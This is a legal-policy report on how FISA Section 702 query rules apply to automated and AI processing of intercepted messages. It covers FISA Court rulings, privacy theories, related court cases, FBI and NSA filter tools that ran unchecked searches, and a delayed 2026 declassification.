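### The 2024 ruling on the CIA

A year later the court considered the CIA capability that processes Section 702 data on arrival and returns it only when an analyst opts in. Judge Anthony Trenga approved the government's request on April 4, 2024, a month after receiving it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court held that the capability was not a query under FISA.

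The CIA's querying procedures define a query much as the NSA's do, but have no separate category of processing. The government didn't add one for the new tool. ODNI reports that the only changes to any agency's procedures that year were additions to the FBI's querying rules. The court considered the CIA tool when it reviewed how the agencies were carrying out their procedures, and found it likely to operate consistently with the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

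*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* gives the fullest public account of the court's reasoning. The court considered the CIA system substantially similar to the NSA processing it had approved in 2023 and applied the same analysis. It found that the system complied with the statute because it never retrieved data without an analyst's proper query. It also found the system reasonable under the Fourth Amendment because the government's interest was strong and the privacy concerns were minimal, given that the tool worked autonomously.

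This ruling bears on the objection about the missing exemption because the court reached the same result for an agency with no exemption in its procedures. The result for the NSA therefore didn't depend on its exemption. The court was interpreting the word "query" in both cases. That makes it less likely that the NSA's drafters had created an exception to the statute, though it doesn't show that the court's interpretation is correct.

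It also leaves the CIA with less written guidance than the NSA. The NSA's procedures expressly state two limits that an engineer can check before adding a feature. At the CIA, the same limits have to be inferred from the court's reasoning and its redacted description of one tool. If the CIA changed the system to send analysts interesting messages without being asked, the court's reasoning suggests that the exemption would no longer apply, because the system would be retrieving data without an analyst's query, but the CIA's querying procedures contain no rule about processing that says so.

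The gap remained a year later, in March 2025, when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed revised CIA procedures. The only change to the querying rules concerned "assignees", people from other agencies who work in CIA buildings but not under CIA direction.

In its 2024 opinion, the court explained that a U.S.-person query usually reflects an interest in a particular American who was never a target, and that it intrudes further on that person's privacy after collection. The court relies on the query rules to limit that intrusion, but those rules don't apply to an automated action that falls outside the definition of a query.

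### Applying the definitions to newer tools

The following five applications are this report's analysis, and no public ruling decides any of them. They use the NSA's definitions because only the NSA is known to have written limits on processing. They also assume that the tools work on raw information.

#### Computing embeddings

Computing an embedding for each new message is probably processing rather than a query, because it fits the word "organize." An embedding places a message near others with similar content, much as an index groups messages by word, and ODNI gives indexing as an example of processing. Also, nobody supplies a search term or sees a result.

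The other half of the definition fits embeddings badly. An embedding isn't "an intelligible form" to a person, and it isn't necessary, because keyword search works without one. An agency would therefore have to rely on the machine-initiated kind of processing, which requires the computation to start automatically, not at an analyst's request.

If an analyst types "missile parts", those words are terms, and comparing their embedding with the stored ones is part of the query. A harder case is the button in many search tools that finds messages similar to the one on the screen. The analyst types nothing, and the software searches with the existing message's embedding. This retrieves raw information, but it is uncertain whether an embedding, which is a list of numbers, is a "term". The court's emphasis on retrieval suggests that it would call this a query. A Justice Department finding about an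 FBI tool supports that reading. The department concluded that choosing a name from a filter's list of participants ran a new query with that person's account as the term. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has described press reports of a later, classified opinion on similar tools at the NSA and CIA, so the court may already have said more about this than is public.

#### Tagging messages by topic

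When a program tags the Ohio email "missile components," it "labels" information, which the definition explicitly mentions. If the tag is only stored in the database until an analyst searches for it, the tagging is processing and the search is a query.

The FBI had a system with standing alerts that automatically marked collected items, and in its 2025 opinion the court said that operating these alerts potentially involved queries. An alert that keeps looking for particular terms resembles a search left running. The FBI works under its own procedures, so this doesn't settle how the NSA's definition applies, but it shows that automatic labeling isn't necessarily exempt from the query rules.

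The same alerts could also cause the FBI to keep items longer, probably unintentionally, because its deletion software could treat any marked item as one that a person had reviewed. One alert, "Mark Empty Products", was supposed to help manage workflow, but it sometimes marked emails whose headers still held information. The FBI switched it off in October 2024 and couldn't determine which markings had come from automated alerts. Longer storage matters to the people in those emails, but it is hard to describe as affirmative use for an "investigative, intelligence analysis, or preventative" purpose, so the NSA's second limit might not cover a similar mistake.

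A notification that twelve new messages have the tag "missile components" shows an analyst something derived from raw information, but none of the messages. The count alone might not be information presented "for human inspection" as the court meant that phrase, but a list of the twelve senders almost certainly would be.

#### Summarizing a mailbox nobody has opened

Suppose a language model summarizes the purchasing agent's whole mailbox before any analyst has opened it. "Summarize" isn't among the four verbs in the definition, and the closest is "curate." The other kind of processing, which makes information intelligible, fits poorly because the emails were already intelligible. The court might still read "curate" broadly enough to cover summarizing, since by its reasoning a stored summary is inert until someone reads it.

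A summary no longer counts as processing once an analyst opens it, because it then "presents information for human inspection." If the analyst requested it by entering the agent's address, the address is a term and the request is a query. If the model summarizes every mailbox overnight and leaves the results in the analyst's inbox, nobody has used a term to get them. Reading those results falls into the same gap between the definitions as scrolling through a target's mailbox without searching.

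A summary might also not count as raw information. Under the NCTC's definition, information stays raw when software has processed it only as far as necessary for evaluation, and a summary arguably goes further. An agency could then say that searching summaries retrieves nothing "unminimized". The definitions don't rule out that reading, but a court would probably resist it, because it would let the government divulge the contents of Americans' messages without a query by having a machine rewrite them first.

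NSA rules require an analyst to review Section 702 information, including any such summary, before the NSA sends it outside the agency. The court's 2025 order requires the government to report promptly any change to that requirement, or any case in which the NSA shared information without the review. The requirement doesn't limit what a machine may show the agency's own analysts.

#### Ranking people by risk

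A model could also score everyone who writes to the purchasing agent by how likely each person is to be a supplier. The limit's wording, "produces and makes affirmative use", requires both production and use. A score that stays in a file has been produced but not used, and calculating it might count as identifying or organizing information. Putting the highest-scoring people on a watchlist is affirmative use, as in the court's no-fly example.

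Most practical uses lie between these. A ranked list on a screen presents information for human inspection, so it isn't processing. A hidden score that only changes the order in which analysts receive messages is harder to classify. It might bring the engineer's emails to an analyst's attention first. That appears to be use for intelligence analysis, but an agency could argue that the score merely organizes the queue, which the definition allows.

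The NSA checks foreigners seeking to enter the United States against Section 702 information. The government treats these checks as queries, although the first of the vetting program's three steps draws on the information automatically, according to the 2025 opinion. The court approved changes to the program in the same 2023 opinion that approved the processing definition. The government has an express exception from the requirement that the checks be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, and a senior NSA official must approve sharing any information about Americans that they turn up. The NSA reported that it had not shared any under that provision.

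When the government wanted to screen individuals automatically, it asked for an exception to the query standard rather than trying to classify the screening as processing. That is some evidence of how its lawyers would view a risk score that leads to decisions about named people. The evidence is only partial because vetting starts with terms for a known traveler, whereas a ranking model can start with the whole database and no name.

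#### Turning one question into ten searches

Suppose an analyst asks who supplies a purchasing agent, and a model rewrites the question as ten searches. Each search fits the definition of a query, because it uses terms to retrieve raw information and the definition doesn't require a person to have chosen those terms. The exemption for processing is unlikely to apply, because the analyst started the searches and expects to see the results.

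The government has already accepted that query terms can come from a source other than an analyst's judgment about a particular search. An NSA system, which the government described as automated, queries Section 702 data using identifiers that the agency targets under Executive Order 12333. The government argued that these searches met the query standard, not that they were exempt from it. In 2025 the court found that conclusion not fully supported and demanded more information.

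The model may read the results of all ten searches but show the analyst the results of only one, which leaves some doubt about whether the other nine count as queries. Nothing from those nine is presented for human inspection, and an agency could argue that the discarded messages never left the machine. But the model has analyzed them to answer an intelligence question, which is close to affirmative use. The court also said it doesn't matter whether the inspector is a person or an algorithm.

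It is also unclear whether the analyst has run one query or ten. If the software adds "rocket components" to "missile parts" and searches for both at once, the phrase "one or more terms" makes this look like one query. If the fourth search uses the Ohio engineer's address, which the model found in the results of the third, it looks like a new query, and it needs its own factual basis. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* doubts that current AI systems can supply that basis without first looking at the protected information. The count matters less for record-keeping, because the engineer's address belongs in the record of U.S.-person terms either way.

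## Whether a machine's reading invades privacy before a person looks

The FISA Court didn't explain why it considered machine processing less intrusive than human review. Legal scholars have argued for at least twenty years about whether it is. The observability argument is the fullest attempt to justify the court's position in the context of Section 702. According to this argument, a machine's handling of private information raises no privacy issue until somebody outside the machine could observe the information or its effects. On this view, a language model could read every stored message without raising a privacy issue until it produced output.

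### The observability argument

The argument runs in three steps:

1. Information sealed inside a machine harms no one.
2. Harm requires that a person see the information, or that the information have some observable effect.
3. Legal scrutiny should therefore attach where information leaves the machine.

The claim about sealed information goes back at least to Richard Posner's *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005). Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy." He reasoned that a computer isn't sentient, and that by sifting messages for names, addresses and phone numbers it keeps most private data away from intelligence officers.

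Whether sifting protects people depends on what would happen without it. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* cites an official estimate that part of the Section 702 program was taking in almost 250 million emails a year by 2011. An analyst who read 200 emails a day, 250 days a year, would get through 50,000, so reading all 250 million would take about 5,000 analysts. Without computers, most of those emails would go unread. Sifting keeps analysts from opening some irrelevant messages by mistake, but it also finds private messages that nobody would otherwise have found.

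The op-ed drew criticism at once. A post on TeachPrivacy, a privacy-law site, called the argument "quite startling and troublesome" and objected that Posner wanted to monitor Americans whether or not anyone suspected them of wrongdoing. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) was also hostile, but it accepted that computers aren't sentient and can't really do anything by themselves. This is a weaker defense of machine searches than it seems, because people decide what the computer looks for and what happens after a match.

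Later scholars explained why a sentient observer should matter. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson argued in 2011 that privacy violations all involve exposure to "an observer capable of judging us and imposing social sanctions." Bruce Boyden wrote in 2012 that a computer is at most a tool for spying and "cannot itself spy on people."

Tokson was trying to protect privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people can lose Fourth Amendment rights in information they reveal to someone else, and courts had begun to treat automated internet systems as if they were people. If a mail provider's scanning software doesn't count as an observer, users keep their rights in the emails it scans. Anyone who says that an agency's software invades privacy therefore has to explain why a provider's software is different. One possible answer is that an agency, unlike a mail provider, can put people on watchlists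 and open investigations.

Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, has turned the idea into a legal test. His *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) argues that the extent of a search depends on what information it exposes to human observation, not on how much raw data passes through the filter. He says courts should measure this mainly by the filter's setting. Suppose a program scans ten million messages for the purchasing agent's address and returns forty. On this account, the government has searched the forty and learned only that the rest don't contain the address.

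Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, compares a scan that finds no match to trying a key in a lock it doesn't fit, which reveals nothing about what is behind the door. He also compares it to a drug-sniffing dog that doesn't alert. But his test counts what a result implies as well as what it states. If a scan of twelve colleagues' mail for messages to a psychiatrist returned eleven names, the result would imply that the scan found no such messages in the twelfth colleague's mail.

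*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* accepts that a machine can do harm with no person involved, as in the FISA Court's no-fly-list example, and so replaces the human observer with "observability." Information is observable if someone could perceive it, understand it or interact with it. The paper treats information inside the machine as inert and argues that the law should examine the acts that move it out. Those acts aren't unlawful just because they move information out, but a court or a statute has to consider them.

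This version accounts for the no-fly-list example but somewhat weakens the original reasoning. An airline employee who turns a passenger away sees a name on a list and none of the passenger's emails. Only an effect of the private information has left the machine, and the note concedes that the harm isn't purely a privacy harm. Posner and Tokson thought machines were harmless because no person learns anything from them. If effects also count, that reason no longer covers every case, and somebody has to work out which effects came from the machine's reading.

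The note also cites in support the law professor Emily Berman, who wrote that government action becomes problematic when it "singles out an individual for scrutiny." A model can single someone out before any person sees a result, so Berman's wording arguably supports the other side.

### Why AI is a hard case for Kerr's test

According to the note *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, Kerr exempts AI-based queries from the analysis because the technology is a black box. Kerr's published article may handle them somewhat differently. Its abstract lists AI queries among the applications it evaluates, and the note's page references suggest that the note's author worked from a draft of Kerr's article.

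Kerr's test needs a filter whose setting a court can read. "A digital filter is dumb," as Kerr's brief puts it, and checks blindly for a match. If the filter is an email address, anyone can say what a match or a failure to match reveals. But a model told to "find likely suppliers" might weigh the engineer's job, debts, travel and tone, and nobody can say exactly what it means that the engineer's name did or didn't come up.

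The note proposes ignoring what happens inside the box and checking only what leaves it. This can establish whether something has come out, but not how much the output reveals about the people whose messages the model read. Kerr's test uses the filter's setting to judge that.

### People who know that a machine is reading

The engineer in Ohio might write less frankly to customers abroad after learning that software reads every message to a foreign target. That would be a loss to the engineer even if no analyst ever opened a message and no information left the machine.

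Psychological research offers some support for this objection. *People Can Be So Fake* (Calo, 2010) cites research suggesting that people are hardwired to react to technologies that imitate people through voice, animation or natural language. A language model imitates people better than anything available in 2010. But Calo was writing about cars, phones and computers that interact directly with their users, and the engineer would never interact with the agency's model, so the evidence is at most suggestive for surveillance software.

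A defender of observability can reply that people fear the machine because they fear what a person will do with its results. Tokson's article reported that internet users distinguish sharply between human and automated observers. If people trusted the rules on what leaves the machine, they would have little reason to censor themselves. The defender can also say that self-censorship depends on what people believe the machine does, so a rumor about a nonexistent program might cause a great deal of it and a secret program would cause none.

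This is a good reply to the claim that machine reading is harmful in itself, but it is a weaker defense of an actual program, because the public can't inspect a classified system to see what comes out of it. An agency might follow every rule and still be unable to give people the confidence that the reply relies on. Stricter controls on the system's output wouldn't help, since the harm didn't come from the output.

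### Inferences that steer the search

Suppose a model is looking for the purchasing agent's suppliers. It infers from the engineer's messages that the engineer is short of money and relies on a cousin for business. It then opens messages between the cousin and another foreign target, and its summary names only the cousin. The model chose those messages because of its inference about the engineer, but the inference does not appear in the summary.

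Kerr answers part of this. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* describes his theory as treating the whole chain, from query to database search to output, as relevant to whether a search was valid, so an agency couldn't defend the final summary while ignoring how the model produced it. Under the note's version, legal scrutiny attaches at the point where the inference put the cousin's name in front of an analyst, because that is an observable effect.

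That may be enough to protect the cousin. It protects the engineer less, because an analyst who reads the summary has no reason to ask what the model concluded about the engineer or whether the conclusion was sound. An observable effect won't prompt a review if nobody can trace it to its cause. The argument therefore depends on some way to reconstruct the steps the model took, which the theory doesn't provide.

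The case is starker if the cousin's messages are useless and the model drops the lead. The model has then drawn a conclusion about one American's finances and read another's correspondence, but its answer shows no trace of either. Anyone who defends observability consistently has to say that neither person's privacy has suffered. Many people would find that hard to accept, though it isn't obvious what the two have lost if the system really retains nothing about them.

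### A sealed store and new rules

Most systems keep the messages they receive, and a later government may search them for purposes that nobody had in mind when the messages arrived. The rules can change, as they did when the drug trade became an approved subject in 2025, and a president can revoke Executive Order 14086.

Machine processing increases the privacy risk of storing messages. Somebody has to search a store of raw messages to learn anything from it, which takes time and some idea of what to look for. If a model has already labeled, summarized and scored everyone's messages, a change in the rules could make the results available the same day.

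One reply is that opening the store is a new act, subject to legal review when it happens. Deletion deadlines limit how much will still be there, and the FISA Court reviews the agencies' procedures every year. But this reply depends on those rules staying as strong as they are now, and the objection is about a future in which they have weakened.

Kerr argued in an earlier article that copying data can be a seizure even when nobody looks at the copy, provided the copying interrupts the data's possession or transmission. The blogger Dissent (2010) reproduced the article's abstract in *Kerr: Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data*. Because the Fourth Amendment covers seizures as well as searches, it can apply to a sealed store of data.

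The seizure theory helps less with Section 702 than one might hope. Four appeals courts have found it reasonable to collect Americans' messages incidentally under Section 702 or the law that preceded it. If the original copying was a lawful seizure, the theory hardly applies to new inferences that a model draws years later from copies the government already holds, because those inferences don't interrupt anything.

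### How the courts divide

No court has publicly ruled on whether a language model invades privacy by reading messages that no person sees. In the closest cases, which concern queries of stored data, courts have disagreed about when the Fourth Amendment applies.

The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes the most important one. Federal agents arrested Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government disclosed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from earlier Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew the plea, lost a motion to exclude the evidence, and pleaded guilty again while keeping his right to appeal.

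In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the government didn't need a warrant to collect a defendant's emails with foreign targets. But the court considered searching the stored emails for an American "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that must itself be reasonable. The judges compared this to the rule that police who lawfully seize a phone still generally need a warrant to look through it. They also worried that if agencies simply keep a huge body of messages for domestic investigators to consult, the program starts to resemble a dragnet. And a query lets investigators focus on a particular American without any reason to think that the person has done something wrong.

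The Second Circuit knew too little about the actual queries to decide whether they were lawful, so it sent the case back. In February 2025, the district court held that a query about a U.S. person ordinarily needs a warrant. The government relied on a foreign intelligence exception, but the court found that it applies only where getting a warrant would have hindered the investigation. The agents had run their queries over many months with no emergency. Hasbajrami still lost, and the evidence stayed in, because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith. As of March 2026, the case was before the Second Circuit again.

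The FISA Court rejects this approach. In its 2024 opinion it held that a U.S.-person query is not a separate Fourth Amendment event, and it judged the program as a whole. It found that the government's interest in national security made the queries reasonable without a warrant because the targeting, minimization and querying rules together limit the intrusion. In 2023 the court called human examination of protected communications a "substantial intrusion," but reasonable when the government acquired the messages properly and a valid query returned them.

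*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the FISA Court, arguing that a phone can reveal a person's whole life, whereas Section 702 databases hold only an American's exchanges with foreign intelligence targets. This is a fair point about most Americans in the database, but less so about someone who writes to a target every day. It also doesn't address the Second Circuit's concern about investigators who focus on an American without a reason. The FISA Court can respond that the query standard requires a factual basis for ordinary queries, but it can't say the same of machine processing.

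The Second Circuit's rule also applies only to queries, as do the bills in Congress that would require warrants for them. If a model's reading isn't a query, a court would have to extend the reasoning about dragnets to cover it.

Both sides can cite the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union obtained a warrant that required Google to find phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. Google produced anonymous location data for 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, including Chatrie. In June 2026 the justices held that the police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's data.

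Chatrie also argued that the warrant was invalid because Google had to scan the records of millions of people to find the few who were nearby. Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had used similar reasoning in a 2024 case, and Kerr urged the justices to reject that reasoning. The justices left the question to the lower court.

The ruling fits the observability argument in one respect, because it places the search at the moment when police gained access to the data, not when Google's computers scanned it. It fits badly where the Supreme Court said that the government's ability to reach anyone's past movements gives it a "virtual panopticon," and that choosing only a few hours of data doesn't make the intrusion less sweeping. That reasoning is based on what the government could see rather than on what a particular scan shows it, which is Kerr's test. The comparison with Section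 702 is also imperfect, since Google held the location records, whereas the agencies already hold the messages.

European law doesn't make everything depend on a single moment. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered Britain's bulk interception program, which came to public attention through Edward Snowden's leaks. The court described four stages:

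1. The agency intercepts communications and stores them for the first time.
2. Computers apply search terms, known as selectors, to the stored material.
3. Analysts examine the messages that the computers selected.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and may share them.

The court held that the right to respect for private life and correspondence applies at every stage, and that the interference grows as the process moves forward. Intercepting a message and discarding it immediately is a fairly minor interference. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines what a particular person wrote. The court found it irrelevant that stored material might be coded and readable only with a computer.

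The court then found that Britain had violated the right through three failures that came before any analyst read a message: no independent body had authorized the interception, the warrant applications didn't describe the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to particular individuals didn't need prior approval.

This approach suits machine reading better, because a court can require safeguards without first deciding whether the machine has run a query. But it gives little guidance on how strong those safeguards should be. A model that reads and interprets every message does far more than match selectors, yet no analyst has examined the messages, so the model's reading falls somewhere between the second and third stages.

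### A report of "no threat found"

Suppose a model reads every message in the database and reports only "no threat found." No person opens a message, the model keeps no notes, and the public doesn't know the program exists.

Posner would see no invasion of privacy. A computer did the reading, and the result gives officers no reason to read anything themselves.

If Kerr's test applied, the result would depend on what the three words reveal about each person. If one correspondent in 100,000 is a real threat and the model catches nine threats out of ten, with hardly any false alarms, the report lowers the chance that the engineer is a threat from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in a million. The government has learned almost nothing about the engineer, as when a dog doesn't alert.

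The same negative result could reveal much more if the model were looking for something else. If an equally accurate model checked an office where each employee had a 20 percent chance of seeing a psychiatrist, and reported that nobody did, that chance would fall to about 2 percent, which is a private fact about everyone in the office. So whether the reading invades privacy depends on what the model was looking for. A court could find that out for a conventional filter, but might not be able to for a model that forms its own idea of a threat, which is presumably why Kerr is wary of applying the test to AI.

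*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* takes the view that a machine's reading has no effect by itself. On this view, the report does have an effect, because a person can see it, and so does any decision to close an investigation based on it. Both would deserve scrutiny, though there would be very little to examine.

The critics would disagree about this program. The objection about self-censorship doesn't apply while the program is secret, because people who don't know about it won't change their behavior. The objection about steering also fails if the model's inferences led only to the report. The worry about a sealed store remains, because the agency still has the messages and can give the model a different instruction later.

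The Second Circuit's reasoning supports both sides. One of the court's main concerns was searching for a particular American, which the model didn't do, but software that reads everybody's messages closely resembles the dragnet the court described. The district court treated queries that returned no Section 702 information as harmless, but it was ruling about evidence in a criminal case. The Supreme Court said in *Chatrie* that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds," so if the model's reading is a search, it is still a search when it finds nothing.

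The FISA Court would probably allow the program. It would weigh a strong government interest against what it regards as a minimal intrusion, and rely on the agency's procedures to control what happened if the model found something. The European court would probably find an interference with everyone whose messages the agency had collected, though a less serious one than if analysts had read them. It would ask which independent body had authorized the program before the model read any messages.

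## Automated tools whose queries went unchecked

American agencies have already used software that ran, or may have run, searches of raw Section 702 information without anyone checking whether the searches met the query rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described three cases in its opinion of March 18, 2025: a filter at the FBI, a set of automatic alerts at the FBI, and an NSA system that took its search terms from another surveillance program. No public document links any of them to a language model, and the filter was little more than a drop-down list. They still show what can happen when software takes over a step at which a person would have had to justify a search.

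A later opinion, from March 17, 2026, reportedly covers more filter tools at several agencies. It is still secret, so the evidence about those tools is much weaker.

### The FBI's participants filter

Since 2014, the filter had been part of the main system in which the FBI stores and searches Section 702 information. The government keeps the system's name secret. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) calls it System 1 and reports that witnesses described it as "antiquated," "clunky" and "brittle."

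The FBI called it an "advanced filter function," and it worked like this:

1. An analyst ran an ordinary query, for example on the purchasing agent's email address.
2. From a drop-down menu or a search bar, the analyst picked an FBI case file number or a particular phone number or email address under surveillance.
3. The system listed the "participants" who had been in contact with the targeted accounts. The drop-down version also showed how many times each one appeared in the results.
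4. The analyst picked a participant and read that person's communications.

The engineer in Ohio might have appeared in such a list next to the number 14, and one click would have brought up those 14 messages. The filter triggered none of the extra rules for U.S.-person queries that would now apply if someone typed the engineer's address into the ordinary search box.

Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division have no access to System 1, but they sometimes observe FBI employees using it during field office reviews and training, which is how they discovered the problem. In August 2024 they became aware of the filter and suspected that each use of it was a separate query. They told the FISA Court, which ordered further reports. After studying the function with technical and legal staff, the division confirmed the suspicion to the court on February 7, 2025.

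The filter could instead have worked only on messages that an earlier query had already returned. The FBI's auditors class sorting, "certain filtering" and searching within results as things an analyst does after a query. The participants filter fell outside that class because, the way engineers had built the system, it ran a new, more specific search. A filter that ran queries could look identical on the screen to one that didn't, so an analyst would have had no way to tell which kind they were using.

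FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general that a test version of the system would help them find features like this one. System 1 is too limited to support a test version. The FBI plans to replace it but has no precise date.

### Past uses that nobody can check

Engineers had not set up System 1 to record uses of the filter, so the Justice Department had no historical data to judge whether past uses were lawful. In March 2025 it was still working with the FBI to find out what records might exist. A year later, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote that it was not possible to track how many times analysts had used the filter.

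Without records, the department could only estimate how many of the filter's queries had met the query standard. It estimated that if the original query was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of them would have met it too, because each one narrowed the original. That is sensible, but a narrower query can fail the standard even when the original meets it. An analyst may have good reason to expect foreign intelligence somewhere among 400 of the purchasing agent's messages, but no reason to expect any in the 14 exchanged with the engineer, which might all be about chess.

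The department concluded that the filter had probably generated U.S.-person queries. Any such queries probably broke the extra rules for searches about Americans, which require approval, written reasons and records, because the system never prompted anyone to follow them. Some might have concerned politicians or journalists, or been intended only to find evidence of a crime. The department found no affirmative evidence of such queries, but it had no log to check.

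The FBI switched the filter off in February 2025 on the department's instructions. It promised that if it decided to switch the filter back on, it would notify the court and explain how the tool would comply. Engineers then changed System 1 so that each use registers as a query and brings up the standard prompts. The department approved the new version later that year, the FBI reactivated the filter, and the department informed the court. Engineers were able to add the records within months, even though users call the system brittle, so its age doesn't explain why there were none before.

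More likely, nobody at the FBI had thought of the filter as a search. It was four years old when Congress defined "query" and required records of U.S.-person terms. The FBI's reforms between 2019 and 2022 applied only to what it recognized as queries, so they did not cover the filter.

### Machine marks mistaken for human review

The FBI's standing alerts marked items automatically, and the bureau's deletion software could wrongly treat those markings as a sign that an employee had reviewed the items.

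The "Mark Empty Products" alert could mark emails that still had information in their headers. It could also mark chats that weren't empty, because service providers had changed the format in which they delivered them. Together, the two programs could keep a person's messages past the FBI's usual five-year deadline on the basis of a review that had never happened.

The FBI couldn't determine how much it had kept too long, because it couldn't tell the machine's markings from those of its employees. The court thought the intrusion was probably small, since an item marked as empty is unlikely to contain much. That seems right for this alert, but it would be harder to say of a tool whose markings expressed a judgment, such as "relevant" or "no threat," because a person relying on the marking would need to know who or what had made it.

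It is less clear whether the alerts ran queries. The court calls them operations "Found to Involve Queries" in its heading but uses the weaker "potentially" in its text, and it did not say how many.

A much larger failure occurred in the same FBI system, which stopped automatically deleting emails and chats without attachments, apparently because of a coding error in a November 2020 software update. The FBI kept 72,391,011 items that it should have deleted, some from Section 702 and some from other FISA surveillance. The FBI could trace what happened to them: employees had opened 130,514 of the items after the deletion date, and the FBI had sent out information from them 193 times. By December 2024, it had purged all but 380 items, which it was holding for litigation or until it finished recalling what it had sent out. The alerts probably did much less harm, but the FBI had no comparable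 way to find the items they affected.

### NSA searches with terms from another program

The third case is the automated NSA system that searches Section 702 information with identifiers selected for collection under Executive Order 12333. The government blacked out the system's name and description, but according to the readable text, analysts could use the system without confirming that their searches met the query standard.

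The two programs define foreign intelligence differently. The executive order's definition includes information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign persons, while FISA requires a connection to a listed threat, to national defense or security, or to foreign affairs. A foreign pop singer's touring schedule fits the first definition but would rarely fit the second. An email address that is a proper target for collection overseas may therefore not justify a search of the Section 702 database.

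By September 2024 the court had asked about this and found the government's response "insufficient." It ordered the government, if it was still investigating on October 1, to say whether the NSA could suspend the searches. On October 1 the government replied that it was still comparing the two definitions and that a suspension "would significantly degrade NSA's ability to produce a complete SIGINT product" (SIGINT is intelligence from intercepted signals).

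On December 27 the government filed a notice that, in the court's words, "purported to be" final. The government conceded that the executive order's definition is broader than FISA's, but argued that the difference has no practical effect. It said that internal policies restrict what the NSA collects under the order, so the identifiers the NSA selects would also satisfy FISA's definition. It concluded that the difference had not led to any improper queries.

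The court was not fully convinced, apparently in part because the government's defense covered only one of the three parts of the query standard, the requirement that a search be for foreign intelligence. It ordered the government to explain how the policies ensure compliance with all three. Even if the NSA chooses every overseas target properly, it may still lack a specific factual basis for expecting the Section 702 database to hold something useful about the target, and the search may not be reasonably tailored.

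The court also asked whether the search terms could include a U.S. person's identifier, in which case the system might have been running U.S.-person queries automatically. The government had until May 1, 2025, to answer both questions. In the public text, the court did not order the NSA to stop the searches in the meantime, and it approved the NSA's procedures.

The NSA case is closer to the worry about language models than the filter is, because with the filter an FBI analyst at least chose each name from the list. At the NSA, somebody had a reason for selecting an identifier under one set of rules, and software then used it under a stricter set without anyone checking whether that reason was still sufficient. The same question would arise if an agentic search took an address from one result and searched for it in another database.

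### The ruling of March 17, 2026

A year later the court approved Section 702 surveillance for another twelve months and, by several accounts, objected to the way agencies filter the results. The opinion is classified, and the most official description of it comes from unclassified government talking points quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*. According to these, the court found that the "proposed approach" for certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies," and the White House had until April 16 to appeal or correct the problems. That was 30 days after the ruling, the period the statute allows for correcting a deficiency. The quoted passages don't name the agencies or explain what the capabilities do.

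The rest comes from the press and from people who have not given their names:

- An anonymous source told Nextgov/FCW that the judge was concerned about filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use on raw data.
- The New York Times reported that the agencies must redesign these tools, because narrowing the results of a search for a foreigner to one American's messages effectively turns it into a U.S.-person query. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed this independently.
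- The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), drawing on the Times and the Washington Post, adds that the FBI had been using another filter similar to the one it shut down, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA reportedly have similar tools.
- WIRED, as VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026) relays it, reported that the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires.

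These accounts are consistent with each other, though they may rest on the same few sources. They differ from the talking points, which refer to a "proposed approach" that "could present deficiencies." That wording sounds like a plan the court wanted changed, whereas the Brennan Center describes violations that had already taken place. The opinion could address both the plan and the violations.

If WIRED's description is right, the ruling probably isn't about the repaired version of the FBI's participants filter, because that version prompts users and records what they do. This supports the Brennan Center's statement that the FBI had a second tool.

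The court's reported reasoning would also go further than the Justice Department's did in 2025. The department called the participants filter a query because of how the FBI's system worked internally. If the Times is right, the court looked at the effect on the American whose messages the analyst singled out. A tool that just hid rows on the screen could then run a U.S.-person query whenever it left only the engineer's messages visible. The same might apply to a chatbot asked to summarize only the engineer's side of a conversation. But a newspaper's paraphrase of a secret opinion is weak evidence for a legal rule, which would depend heavily on the opinion's exact wording.

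### The missed release date

The wording of the March ruling should have been public by September 13, 2026. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, explains that opinions containing significant legal interpretations must go through a declassification review and be public within 180 days. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is responsible for this.

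The government has missed the 180-day deadline before. ODNI (2025) announced the release of the court's September 2024 opinion in May 2025, well past the deadline. The opinion that describes the participants filter came out two days before its deadline (ODNI, 2025).

| Date of opinion | Date of release | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| September 17, 2024 | May 2, 2025 | 227 |
| March 18, 2025 | September 12, 2025 | 178 |
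| March 17, 2026 | No release known by December 5, 2026 | 263 so far |

Lateness alone is therefore weak evidence that officials are hiding something. But the current delay is already the longest of the three and has coincided with a debate in Congress over whether to restore the law.

Congress is probably better informed than the public. ODNI said in May 2025 that the Justice Department had given the relevant committees a classified copy of the September 2024 opinion within 45 days because the opinion contained a significant or novel interpretation of the law. On the same timetable, the committees would have received the 2026 ruling by May 1, about six weeks before the House vote that let Section 702 lapse. But members who have read the ruling can't describe its classified parts to voters or most outside experts.

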